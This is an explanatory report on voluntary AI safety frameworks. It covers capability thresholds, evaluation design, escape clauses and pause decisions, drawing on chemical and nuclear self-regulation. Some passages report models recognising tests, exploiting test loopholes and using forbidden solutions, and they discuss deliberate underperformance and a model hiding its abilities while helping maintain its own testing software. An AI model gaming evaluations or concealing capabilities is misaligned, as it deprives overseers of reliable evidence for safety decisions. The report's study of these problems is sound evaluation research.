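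Companies choose whether to join, which could distort the comparison. Those with the hardest problems may have joined because they most needed a better reputation. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used statistical methods intended to correct for this, with data from 1988 to 2001. Their result was worse for the programme, as they estimated that members' plants emitted about 16 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than they would have if the companies had not joined.

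The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got the opposite result for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants by about 69 percent, or roughly three a year for every 100 plants. This was the same programme in the same years, still with no outside certification.

The most likely explanation is that the two harms affect different people. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, kills its workers and puts it in the news. Routine emissions mostly harm neighbours, who may never learn which plant made them ill. Good safety codes can help managers prevent explosions, which they already want to do, but cutting emissions costs the company money for other people's benefit. Without inspection or penalties, a company may use its membership to look responsible while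 doing less.

Both kinds of harm have counterparts in AI. Jailbreak filters and secure research systems protect the developer from lawsuits and scandal as well as protecting everyone else, so it makes sense that frameworks have had their clearest effects there. Holding back a profitable model because of a small chance of global catastrophe is more like cutting emissions, since the company bears the whole cost and the benefit goes mostly to strangers. The evidence from the chemical industry gives little reason to expect an unenforced promise to make a company do that. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a partial exception, but it came two months after a break-in made the harm to the company itself very clear.

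### Nuclear reactors

American nuclear operators built a much stronger programme through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Teams that include staff from other operators visit each plant about every two years, inspect it for weeks and give it a grade. The grades are not public, but company heads learn how their plants compare with everyone else's.

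INPO can't fine anyone or close a reactor, so it relies on others to put pressure on bad operators. The industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Chief executives don't want their peers to see them ranked at the bottom. And the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a plant down.

Joseph Rees described how this works in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of the institute. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the federal regulator closed it in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a damning account of the company's management, and the top executives soon left. INPO's knowledge of the plant mattered, but its criticism had achieved little until the regulator acted.

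Nuclear operators also share liability. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, a company buys private insurance for each reactor. If an accident causes more damage than this insurance covers, all the reactor owners in the country must contribute, up to well over $100 million per reactor. One badly run plant can therefore cost every competitor money. It can also turn the public against all of them, as Three Mile Island did.

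Safety improved greatly under this system. The average reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year in 1980, and less than once a year by the late 1990s. But it is uncertain how much of this improvement INPO caused, because every American operator belongs to it, which leaves no comparison group, and the federal regulator tightened its own rules in the same years. The evidence that INPO works therefore has a weaker design than the evidence that Responsible Care did not reduce pollution, even though the improvement was larger.

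| | Responsible Care, up to 2001 | INPO | AI risk frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Members assessed themselves | Regular visits by experts and staff of rival operators | Developers test their own models; outsiders examine some of them by agreement |
| Penalties | Little beyond the threat of expulsion | Higher premiums, loss of standing, a regulator that can close plants | Embarrassment; in California, legal penalties for breaking one's own framework |
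| Shared liability | None | Every owner pays towards a major accident | None |
| Measured effect | More pollution, fewer accidents | Large improvement, cause uncertain | Stronger filters and some short pauses, cause partly uncertain |

We can't tell from two programmes which of INPO's features did the most good. Responsible Care's accident results suggest that penalties are not always necessary, but its pollution results suggest that they are when a company spends more on safety than it gains from it. Inspection and penalties also depend on each other. The mutual insurer had to know which operators were careless before it could charge them more, and INPO's criticism of Peach Bottom achieved little until someone could impose a penalty.

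Shared liability is the feature AI developers most clearly lack. They have some common interest, because a disaster at one company could bring strict rules for all. But no developer has to pay for a rival's accident or has a right to inspect its safeguards, and each could win customers if a rival had to stop.

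## How capability thresholds are set and tested

OpenAI restricted work on Astra, and Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, because neither company could rule out that its model had crossed a capability threshold. The protections in a framework therefore depend on how a developer describes dangerous abilities and how well it can test for them. The developer has to design a test for the abilities that could lead to a feared event, then use the score to decide what to do with the model. A mistake at any step can leave a dangerous model without safeguards or delay a harmless one.

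### From a feared harm to a decision

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is one example. One threshold in Anthropic's policy at the time covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's biological weapons programme. Anthropic described a related trial in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release.

| Step | Anthropic's version for Claude Opus 4.6 |
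|---|---|
| A way harm could happen | A second-tier state weapons programme uses the model to become as good as a first-tier one |
| The capability it needs | Designing new weapons, greatly speeding up existing work or removing technical barriers |
| A test for that capability | Experts with doctorates use the model to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus |
| The score that counts as a warning | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures on average, out of a possible 18 |
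| A safety margin | No fixed figure, only informal forecasts of how much the results might improve |
| The decision | The average was 6.6, and Anthropic judged the model to be below the threshold |

The early steps are the least certain. Anthropic admitted that it had a limited understanding of the attackers, the abilities that mattered to them and the real risk those abilities would create, partly because it lacked access to restricted information. The trial also measures only how well people can write a protocol. A worrying score could be a false alarm if a weapons programme mainly lacks skilled laboratory staff, and a reassuring score on a known virus is weak evidence of safety if the programme mainly lacks ideas for new weapons.

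In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote the threshold to make it more specific. The earlier wording covered a model that could "significantly" help a weapons team with millions of dollars and recent graduates of top doctoral programmes. The new wording covers a model that can replace a specialist whom such a team would otherwise have to recruit from a pool of a few hundred. This makes a trial easier to design, because the wording specifies which participants to recruit and what knowledge they should lack.

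Developers can set a limit on a model's test score, on its ability or on the danger itself. *Responsible Scaling*, a 2024 paper by the AI policy think tank IAPS that compares Anthropic's policy with British government guidance, gives an example of the third kind.

| Limit | Example | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation threshold | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures in the virus trial | How people did on this task with this model | Whether real attackers would do as well |
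| Capability threshold | The model can replace a scarce weapons specialist | That the model needs stronger protections | How likely anyone is to misuse the ability successfully |
| Risk threshold | A 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe caused by AI | How much danger is acceptable | Whether a particular model stays within the limit |

A risk threshold addresses what people care about most, but testing a model provides only some of the numbers needed to apply it. For example, testing can't determine how many groups will try to make a catastrophic weapon. If 20 groups try each year, and a model raises each group's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, the model adds about 0.4 percentage points to the yearly risk, forty times the limit in the table. If only two groups try, and the model raises each group's chance to 1.5 in 10,000, it adds 0.01 points and just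 meets the limit.

### The margin in Anthropic's first policy

Testing takes time, and a model may become dangerous while it is still in training. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic tried to solve this problem by making its tests trigger early and committing to run them after every fourfold rise in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. For example, if a company doubles its training compute and uses a method that gets twice as much out of each unit, effective compute rises fourfold and a round of tests is due.

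Anthropic committed to the fourfold interval, but it only "aimed" to design its tests with a sixfold buffer between the point where a test would trigger and the point where the model would become dangerous.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute:

1. With a sixfold buffer, the tests trigger at 100 units.
2. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model at 99 units, just too early to get a warning.
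3. The next tests come after a fourfold rise, at 396 units, and they trigger.
4. Effective compute can still rise by a factor of about 1.5 before it reaches 600.

The worst-case reserve is the buffer divided by the interval, or 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. Anthropic needed this reserve because it planned to keep training during the tests. If the model took 60 days of steady training to reach 396 units, it would become dangerous about a month later, so the company would have to finish the tests and make a decision before then.

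The reserve disappears if the tests are less sensitive than planned. With a threefold buffer, they would trigger at 200 units, a third of the 600-unit danger point. A model tested at 199 units would look safe, and the next round, after a fourfold increase, would come at 796, about a third beyond the danger point. Any buffer smaller than the fourfold interval could fail this way.

Anthropic had no reliable way to measure the buffer, because doing so required knowing how abilities grow with effective compute in models that nobody had trained yet. Developers can also improve a finished model through further training or better tools, so the company promised to test every three months even if compute had not risen. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that gains in ability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's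 initial training.

Anthropic had also decided what to do when a test triggered. If it already had the containment measures for the next level, it would activate them and continue training. Otherwise it would pause and investigate. What happened next depended on the result:

- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write a new one and update the policy before it resumed training.
- If the model was close to the danger point, training would stay paused until the company had defined the next safety level and put its containment measures in place.
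- If the model had already passed the danger point, staff would immediately lock down the weights, and senior executives would consider deleting them.

### From fixed tests to an argument

In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but dropped the fixed tests and the sixfold buffer. Anthropic explains in the policy's change log that fixed tests could miss new dangers or trigger far too early. Its most accurate tests also changed so often that getting board approval in advance had become impractical. It dropped the buffer because it couldn't predict one confidently, although it still hoped to have one eventually.

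Anthropic now had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. According to version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic had to do four things:

- Describe the most likely and most damaging ways that attackers could use the model, and argue that it had left out no substantial risk.
- Run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that low scores did not come from faults in the tests.
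- Show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful results, even from a version of the model without safety training.
- Forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next full round of tests.

If the company could not make an affirmative case that the model was below the threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. This was stricter than a fixed pass mark in that an inconclusive result led to more protection. Anthropic activated ASL-3 under this rule.

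The new approach also gave the company more discretion. In 2023 a reader could have checked whether a model had succeeded at half of a listed set of autonomy tasks. Checking whether evidence is "strong" or whether a model is "sufficiently" far from a threshold is much harder. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made that judgement and shared it with the board before going ahead. Under the first policy, Anthropic needed the board's approval to replace an overcautious test, because doing so meant formally changing the policy. After October 2024 staff could change the tests without asking the board.

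### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm. It reaches Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat.

| Area | High | What High triggers | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before outside release | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human help |
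| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits important software flaws automatically | The same, plus safeguards against misbehaviour by the model before large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
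| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

In all three areas, a Critical rating like Astra's triggers a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

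The two tests for Critical self-improvement give very different amounts of warning. OpenAI calls the superhuman researcher a leading indicator and the fivefold speed a lagging one. If a company waited for three months of fivefold progress before it acted, it would already have made about as much progress as it used to make in 15 months. The leading indicator should come sooner, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it would recognise a superhuman researcher.

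OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests a model may have reached High or Critical capability. Its Safety Advisory Group can then ask for slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attempts by experts to misuse the model. The group considers all the evidence, so a test score alone doesn't determine the model's level. OpenAI also treats its results as a lower bound on the model's capability, because people may later find ways to get better performance from the same model.

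OpenAI sets High and Critical levels for a danger only if it can measure the ability behind it. It therefore keeps several worrying abilities on a separate research list without these levels, including deliberately underperforming on tests, undermining safeguards and acting for long periods without human direction. This is a serious gap, because a model that could hide its abilities might also score below the thresholds OpenAI does have. If OpenAI finds a model underperforming on purpose, it plans to overcome this or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's real ability.

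### The threshold for automating AI research

Automated AI research is the hardest ability to define. Anthropic worries that it could speed up progress so much that the company's methods of assessing and limiting risk no longer work. It could also be an early sign that models can automate other kinds of research, such as weapons development.

Anthropic's old lower threshold was the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. The company tested for this with short research tasks and chose scores below which it could easily rule the ability out. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 barely reached those scores. Anthropic then asked 18 staff who used the model heavily, and none thought it could fully replace an entry-level researcher. The company expected future models to master nearly all short, well-defined tasks while still failing at projects that last for weeks. Because it had promised sabotage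 reports for stronger models, it could follow its policy "without making difficult calls about edge cases".

Three months later, Claude Opus 4.6 did so well that Anthropic could no longer use most of these tests to rule anything out. Anthropic then asked 16 technical staff whether, with three months of better tools, the model would be more likely than not to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it.

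Some of the five worrying answers conflicted with the respondents' other statements, so Anthropic contacted all five. Each had judged an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic about the model's abilities after thinking again. The company therefore reported that none of the 16 believed the model could replace a researcher. It described no similar follow-up with the other 11, who might also have misunderstood the question. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's finding rested primarily on this survey.

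Staff also estimated how much the model raised their productivity, with answers ranging from 30 to 700 percent and a median of 100 percent. If estimates within one company vary this much, a threshold based on how much AI speeds up research will be very hard to measure.

Anthropic kept a higher threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, but it rewrote the definition several times:

| Version | What would count |
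|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | A dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost; or progress twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same, except that progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate ever seen without significant help from AI |

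Readers could take version 3.0 to mean either that AI doubled the rate of progress or that it doubled researchers' productivity. Anthropic meant the rate of progress and gave an example. Suppose that in an ordinary year, computing power triples and methods become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so effective compute grows 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

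Increasing effective compute 81-fold in a year is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose AI doubles the rate at which methods improve, so that they become nine times as efficient in a year, while computing power still triples. Effective compute then grows 27-fold, which is one and a half years of ordinary progress. To reach 81-fold while computing power only triples, researchers would have to fit three years' worth of ordinary improvement in methods into one.

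Faster progress would also leave less time for testing. Effective compute takes about seven and a half months to rise fourfold if it grows ninefold a year, but less than four months if it grows 81-fold a year.

Version 3.4 settled that the threshold is not met if AI only offsets a slowdown in research from another cause. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut a year's growth in effective compute from ninefold to threefold, but AI's contribution kept it at ninefold. Ninefold growth is two threefold increases in a year instead of one, so AI has doubled the rate, which could have met the definition in version 3.1. It would not meet the one in version 3.4, because the overall pace is no faster than before.

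Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of rapid self-improvement, and that steady overall progress doesn't show that progress will soon accelerate. That purpose is reasonable, but the change makes the threshold harder to reach. Research might depend heavily on AI, and so be hard for people to supervise, long before it reached twice the historical pace. However, Anthropic can count acceleration it expects as well as acceleration it has observed, as it did when it declared the threshold met in November.

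### Missed alarms and false alarms

A model can look much weaker than it is if testers don't give it good tools. In one research task, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 speed up kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculations on AI chips. With Anthropic's standard tools, the model's best speedup was 190 times, slightly below what the company would expect from eight hours of expert work. With an experimental set of tools, the same model reached 427 times, well above what the company would expect from 40 hours.

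To reduce this problem, Anthropic tests several versions of a model from different stages of training, including some without safety training, and uses the highest score. It also runs each automated research test 30 times and usually reports the best result. This makes missed alarms less likely, but it can make a model look more reliable than it is.

Differences between trials can be just as misleading. In the virus trial, experts using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, compared with 5.6 for those using the older Opus 4.5. But the Opus 4.6 group had three days, while the Opus 4.5 group had four. Nobody can tell from these averages alone whether the newer model was less helpful or its users ran out of time.

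Trials of novices are the most direct way to find out whether a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. Researchers compare a group that uses the model with one that doesn't. But few novices are likely to finish a difficult laboratory task, so a trial needs many people to detect even a large effect. If the model doubled the success rate from 5 to 10 percent, a trial with 50 people in each group would have about two or three successes without the model and five with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

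Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. These may have been false alarms, and Anthropic's later research on its own models was inconclusive. Acting without proof was still sensible, because a dangerous model could have done harm during the months it would have taken to get a clear result.

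Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. In one experiment, Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test in Claude Opus 4.6. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse, though most other results changed little, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Mowshowitz agreed that test recognition was not yet distorting the results much. The effect may be larger for more capable models, especially in tests of what a model would choose to do.

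Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly used forbidden solutions in two parts of the kernel task. Anthropic's staff, working under time pressure, relied heavily on the model to fix the testing software and analyse the results. A model with dangerous aims could use that role to hide its abilities. The company found no evidence that Opus 4.6 had such aims, but it warned that as models improve, staff may accept changes to the testing software that they don't fully understand.

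False alarms are common too. Opus 4.6 reached the warning scores on all six short computational biology tasks in one set and beat human experts on another biology test. It also scored 60 percent on a set of unusual biology questions, while biologists with doctorates had scored 14 percent on a sample of them. Anthropic still judged the model below the threshold for helping state weapons programmes, because the experts in the virus trial made many serious errors and other specialists found that the model rarely produced new ideas.

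The research tests also gave mixed results. Opus 4.6 passed most of the harder tasks, but in an easier test it solved an average of only 21.2 of 45 software problems, just below the mark of 22.5. Staff thought it couldn't manage the ambiguity of a week-long project. A model can therefore score well on short tasks without being able to do a job that takes weeks, and a low score on one test doesn't rule out unusual strength elsewhere.

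Anthropic has since avoided some of these judgements by comparing new models with older ones. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not go beyond the company's most capable one. This comparison saves work, but any mistake in Anthropic's assessment of the stronger model carries over to the new one.

### Rough thresholds and gaming

With errors this large, a developer can often find a reason to set aside a bad result. Some of Anthropic's changes look like the gaming that Habryka feared. In the virus trial, Anthropic once planned to treat an average below 4.5 critical failures as an important warning. Opus 4.5 came close, with an average of 5.6. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the threshold to 1.8, so a model now has to be much more helpful to trigger the warning.

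Anthropic made this change after consulting experts, who may have been right that a protocol with four serious errors is still useless. The change did not affect the verdict on Opus 4.6, because people using the model made too many errors to trigger either warning. But a company that adjusts its thresholds as models approach them can always give a technical reason, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic changed this one because it was poorly set or because it was inconvenient.

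Even so, critics can see this change only because Anthropic had published a figure. If it had used only its general impression of each model, it could have become more tolerant without anyone noticing. The pre-set scores for AI research were useful in the same way. Anthropic couldn't determine from them whether a model could replace a researcher, but when Opus 4.5 reached them, the company admitted that its verdict had become uncertain and promised sabotage reports for stronger models.

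Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6 with ASL-3 protections. But he also thought that formal tests no longer revealed much and that the system for making such decisions "has broken down". He thought every other company's system was worse.

A rough threshold is most useful when a developer has to add protection if it can't interpret the test result. The developer then benefits from fixing a faulty test, since a better one might show that the extra protection is unnecessary. If the developer can carry on as before whenever the evidence is unclear, it has little reason to improve its tests and some reason to leave them vague. But the stricter rule also increases the pressure to declare that a model is safely below the threshold. Developers are therefore most tempted to game a threshold when crossing it would hurt them most. Anthropic's sabotage reports avoided this problem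 because they took little enough effort to write whether or not a model had crossed the threshold, but no company can treat a long pause the same way.

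## Whether one developer should hold back when rivals do not

A developer controls only its own models, but the risk of an AI catastrophe depends on everyone who builds powerful ones. If a careful company stops work, its customers, investors and researchers may move to a careless rival. Anthropic gave this as its reason for ending its pause commitment. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes a similar point from Google DeepMind, which accepts that its framework can protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

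### What a pause gains and costs

In an invented example, a careful developer's models add 2 units of risk to the world and a careless developer's add 5, for a total of 7. If the careful developer pauses, it removes its own 2 units. But the careless developer then gains customers and staff and builds dangerous models sooner, and the careful one may have to end some safety research that would have made everyone's models less dangerous.

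| | Risk from speeding up the rival | Risk from lost safety research | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Pause with small side effects | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Pause with large side effects | 1.5 | 1 | 7.5 |

Pausing is worthwhile only if its two harms total less than 2 units. The rival's original 5 units make no difference, because they exist whether or not the careful company pauses. A company therefore can't justify continuing just by showing that its rival is more dangerous. It has to show that its own pause would make the rival even more dangerous or would end very important research.

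Both drawbacks depend on the length of the pause. A two-week pause gives a rival very little, while a two-year pause could give it the lead. A paused company can also move staff into safety research, so it loses only the safety research that needs newer models or the money from selling them. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes "safety progress", the ability to develop new capabilities safely, from "capability restraint", the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing for himself. A long pause by one company could slow safety progress somewhat and still produce little restraint across the industry, because its rivals can carry on.

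Nobody can measure these costs in advance, and the company that estimates them stands to lose money by pausing. The early frameworks therefore had to specify when a rival's conduct could release a company from its own requirements, and what the company would have to admit if it used the exception.

### How the escape clauses changed

METR's 2023 proposal included the escape clause that Campos attacked as the "white knight clause". METR worried that frameworks could increase risk if cautious developers slowed down and incautious ones did not, so it allowed an exception but required an admission that would make using it embarrassing. Later versions kept the exception but softened the admission.

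| Provision | When the company may relax its requirements | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's suggestion, September 2023 | Rivals' scaling poses an unacceptable risk, and the company has exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive advocacy for regulation | Tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its own scaling is no longer safe; keep working with governments to limit every developer |
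| Anthropic's first policy, September 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent, if AI would help in the defence | Consult governments and make the case publicly as far as possible |
| Anthropic's second policy, October 2024 | Another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models; put significant effort into persuading the American government to regulate |
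| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | OpenAI rigorously confirms that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Acknowledge the change publicly; judge that it does not meaningfully increase overall risk; stay more protective than the other developer and share evidence of this |

METR wanted the company to admit to immediate catastrophic risks, including those from its own models. The company would still have to test rigorously, and it would have a strong reason to finish its protections, because then it would not have to announce that it was building something dangerous.

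Anthropic's first exception was much narrower than METR's. An ordinary competitor with mediocre safeguards would not have triggered it, which is presumably why Campos preferred it. The 2024 version removed most of that difference. A commercial rival could trigger the exception even before its model reached the threshold, and Anthropic could then relax its safeguards by arguing that this would add little to the danger.

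OpenAI's conditions are stricter than METR's in one respect, because the company must confirm what its rival has done and may adjust its safeguards only in the area concerned. But it has to announce only that it is making the adjustment, whereas METR would have required it to announce that its own work was unsafe. Such an admission would make little sense under OpenAI's clause, which the company may use only if it believes that overall risk will hardly change.

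METR's version also has a practical weakness. Karnofsky, who helped develop the proposal, now thinks it assumed that tests would give clearer results than they have. A company that can't show whether its models are safe or dangerous could not honestly announce an immediate catastrophic risk. It could still honestly give a weaker warning that it no longer had good evidence of safety.

### Measuring risk against everyone else's

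Anthropic's 2024 clause and OpenAI's clause both rely on marginal risk, the risk a developer's models add to the risk already posed by others. This is sometimes the right measure. If anyone can download a model that gives complete instructions for a weapon, another company protects few people by blocking the same instructions in its own product.

This reasoning becomes a problem when every company follows it. Suppose ten developers each contribute 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of catastrophe, for a total of 1 percent. One of them relaxes its safeguards and doubles its contribution, raising the total to 1.1 percent. The company can plausibly call this a small change. If the other nine do the same for the same reason, the total reaches 2 percent. The argument also gets easier to make as the total risk rises. The first company increased the total by 10 percent, but the last increases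 it by only about 5 percent, from 1.9 to 2.

OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase could fail in this way, because the company applies it to one decision at a time. Its promise to stay more protective than the other developer also guarantees little protection. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99 percent of attacks and a rival's stopped 60 percent, OpenAI could let its own fall to 61 percent and still keep that promise, even though 39 times as many attacks would succeed.

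A fixed baseline avoids some of this drift. OpenAI measures the help a model gives to novice weapon-makers against the tools available in 2021, and for its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A new model therefore can't stay below these thresholds just because last year's models were already dangerous. But the baseline can still move when OpenAI reviews its safeguards, because its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other developers' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. Rivals' low standards could therefore influence an ordinary review without OpenAI formally using its escape clause.

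Anthropic's current policy has no promise to pause, so it no longer needs an exception to one. Instead, it has rules for decisions that rest on marginal risk. If Anthropic concludes that the industry's overall risk is high, and justifies going ahead partly by how little it adds, its Risk Report has to cover four things:

- how its models and protections compare with those of its competitors
- how much that comparison affected its assessment
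- what anyone gains from Anthropic keeping its models or making them more capable
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Anthropic's policy gives the public more information than OpenAI's clause does. But Anthropic doesn't promise to stay safer than its rivals, and it defines marginal risk analysis by reference to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Much of that risk is avoidable, because it is created by other companies that may be making the same argument about Anthropic.

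### Anthropic's promises about its competitors

In Appendix A of the policy, Anthropic makes three commitments that depend on what its competitors do. Two of them apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or will imminently build one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
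| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

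These commitments make sense where they apply. A company that is far ahead can wait because no rival is close enough to overtake it. If all its rivals are careful, it can't cite their recklessness as a reason to continue. And copying a protection that takes few resources gives a rival little advantage.

None of the three cases in the appendix covers a close race with careless competitors. People most want to know what Anthropic will do in such a race, and Anthropic itself described one when it argued for dropping its pause commitment. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix leaves out, but it doesn't promise to.

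Anthropic would also find it hard to know that the conditions hold. It would need to know what its rivals are training and using internally to establish that it has a clear lead, and it would need access to their security, monitoring and tests to establish that they are all safe. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a case applies. When it has been unsure whether a model has a dangerous capability, it has generally favoured more protection, but under the appendix it is released from the commitment when it is unsure, because each promise depends on clear or strong evidence.

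This already matters, because in November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold for automated research. Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that no other developer is close to it. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September, lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. Anthropic probably can't show that every competitor has contained catastrophic risk either, and OpenAI's recent incidents would make that harder. So the commitments may constrain Anthropic very little in the situation they were written for.

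Promises to be careful if rivals are careful could do more if other companies adopted them. Suppose two developers each promised to be careful whenever the other was demonstrably careful. If both started out careful and could prove it, neither would have an excuse to stop, but if both started out careless, neither would have to change. Such promises can preserve caution once someone has established it, provided each company lets the other see enough to trust it.

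### An alarm or a false alarm

The example so far leaves out how a pause would affect people outside the industry. Supporters of a pause by one company think it would make that company's warning believable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) complains that Anthropic's work on risk and regulation has brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (seeking rules that suit itself). A company that gave up sales by pausing would be harder to accuse of hype, and officials who had ignored its reports might ask what it had seen.

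Karnofsky expects the opposite. In defending Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, he argued that a company that stopped alone on ambiguous evidence would look alarmist and help its rivals. People might also take its next warning less seriously.

Suppose the pause that raised total risk from 7 units to 7.5 might also persuade governments to restrain the rival, which would remove 5 units. With these invented numbers, the pause is worthwhile on average if the chance of persuading them is above 10 percent. If a failed alarm also adds 1 unit of risk, because nobody listens the next time, the chance has to be above 25 percent. Two people who agree about how dangerous the models are could therefore reasonably disagree about the pause, because they differ on whether governments are ready to act.

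OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 provides a little evidence. Rivals did not immediately follow, and Anthropic said it had no need to pause, but OpenAI was not widely ridiculed. On 6 September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" and said he expected AI companies to slow down voluntarily for safety, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026). The same month, Amodei wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that protections could keep up.

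This counts somewhat against the view that rivals treat every pause as an opportunity. But it is only weak evidence that a pause warns others of danger, because Amodei's first reason was how fast AI had advanced since the summer. OpenAI had also just had a very public break-in, so people could see the danger without relying on a developer's word. No leading developer has yet tried a long pause because of ambiguous test results, the case Karnofsky had in mind.

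### Common thresholds

A company loses less by stopping if its rivals stop at the same point. At present they would stop at different points, because their thresholds differ. Anterola and colleagues compared the thresholds for hacking at the three leading developers. OpenAI has two, High and Critical, which describe what a model can do. Google DeepMind has one, which depends on whether a model adds to expected harm on a severe scale. Anthropic has none. It once listed sophisticated cyberattacks as a possible danger without setting a threshold, but dropped the category in version 3.0 of its framework.

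The same model could therefore reach High at OpenAI without triggering anything at Google DeepMind. A company with a weak or vague threshold can release models sooner while claiming much the same commitments as everyone else, which puts pressure on stricter companies to match it.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum, with a shared way of measuring it, that any company could exceed. For misuse, they would base it on expected harm. For each kind of attack, they multiply three numbers:

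**expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success**

They then subtract the harm expected without AI and add up the differences for all kinds of attack. Suppose criminals attempt one kind of attack 10,000 times a year, 1 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a model raises attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 2 percent, the expected harm is $300 million, so the model adds $200 million.

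The method also multiplies the added harm by a factor that depends on how the company releases the model. Public access through the company's own servers has a factor of 1. If limiting access to trusted customers had a factor of 0.2, the added harm would fall to $40 million. If publishing the weights had a factor of 3, because anyone could strip out the safeguards, it would rise to $600 million. A company could therefore meet the common minimum by restricting access to a model instead of abandoning it.

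A successful attack usually has several stages, and the attacker has to get through all of them, so the estimate is very sensitive to a model's ability. If an attack has five stages and the attacker has a 60 percent chance at each, the attack succeeds about 8 percent of the time. If a model raises each chance to 80 percent, the attack succeeds about 33 percent of the time, or about four times as often.

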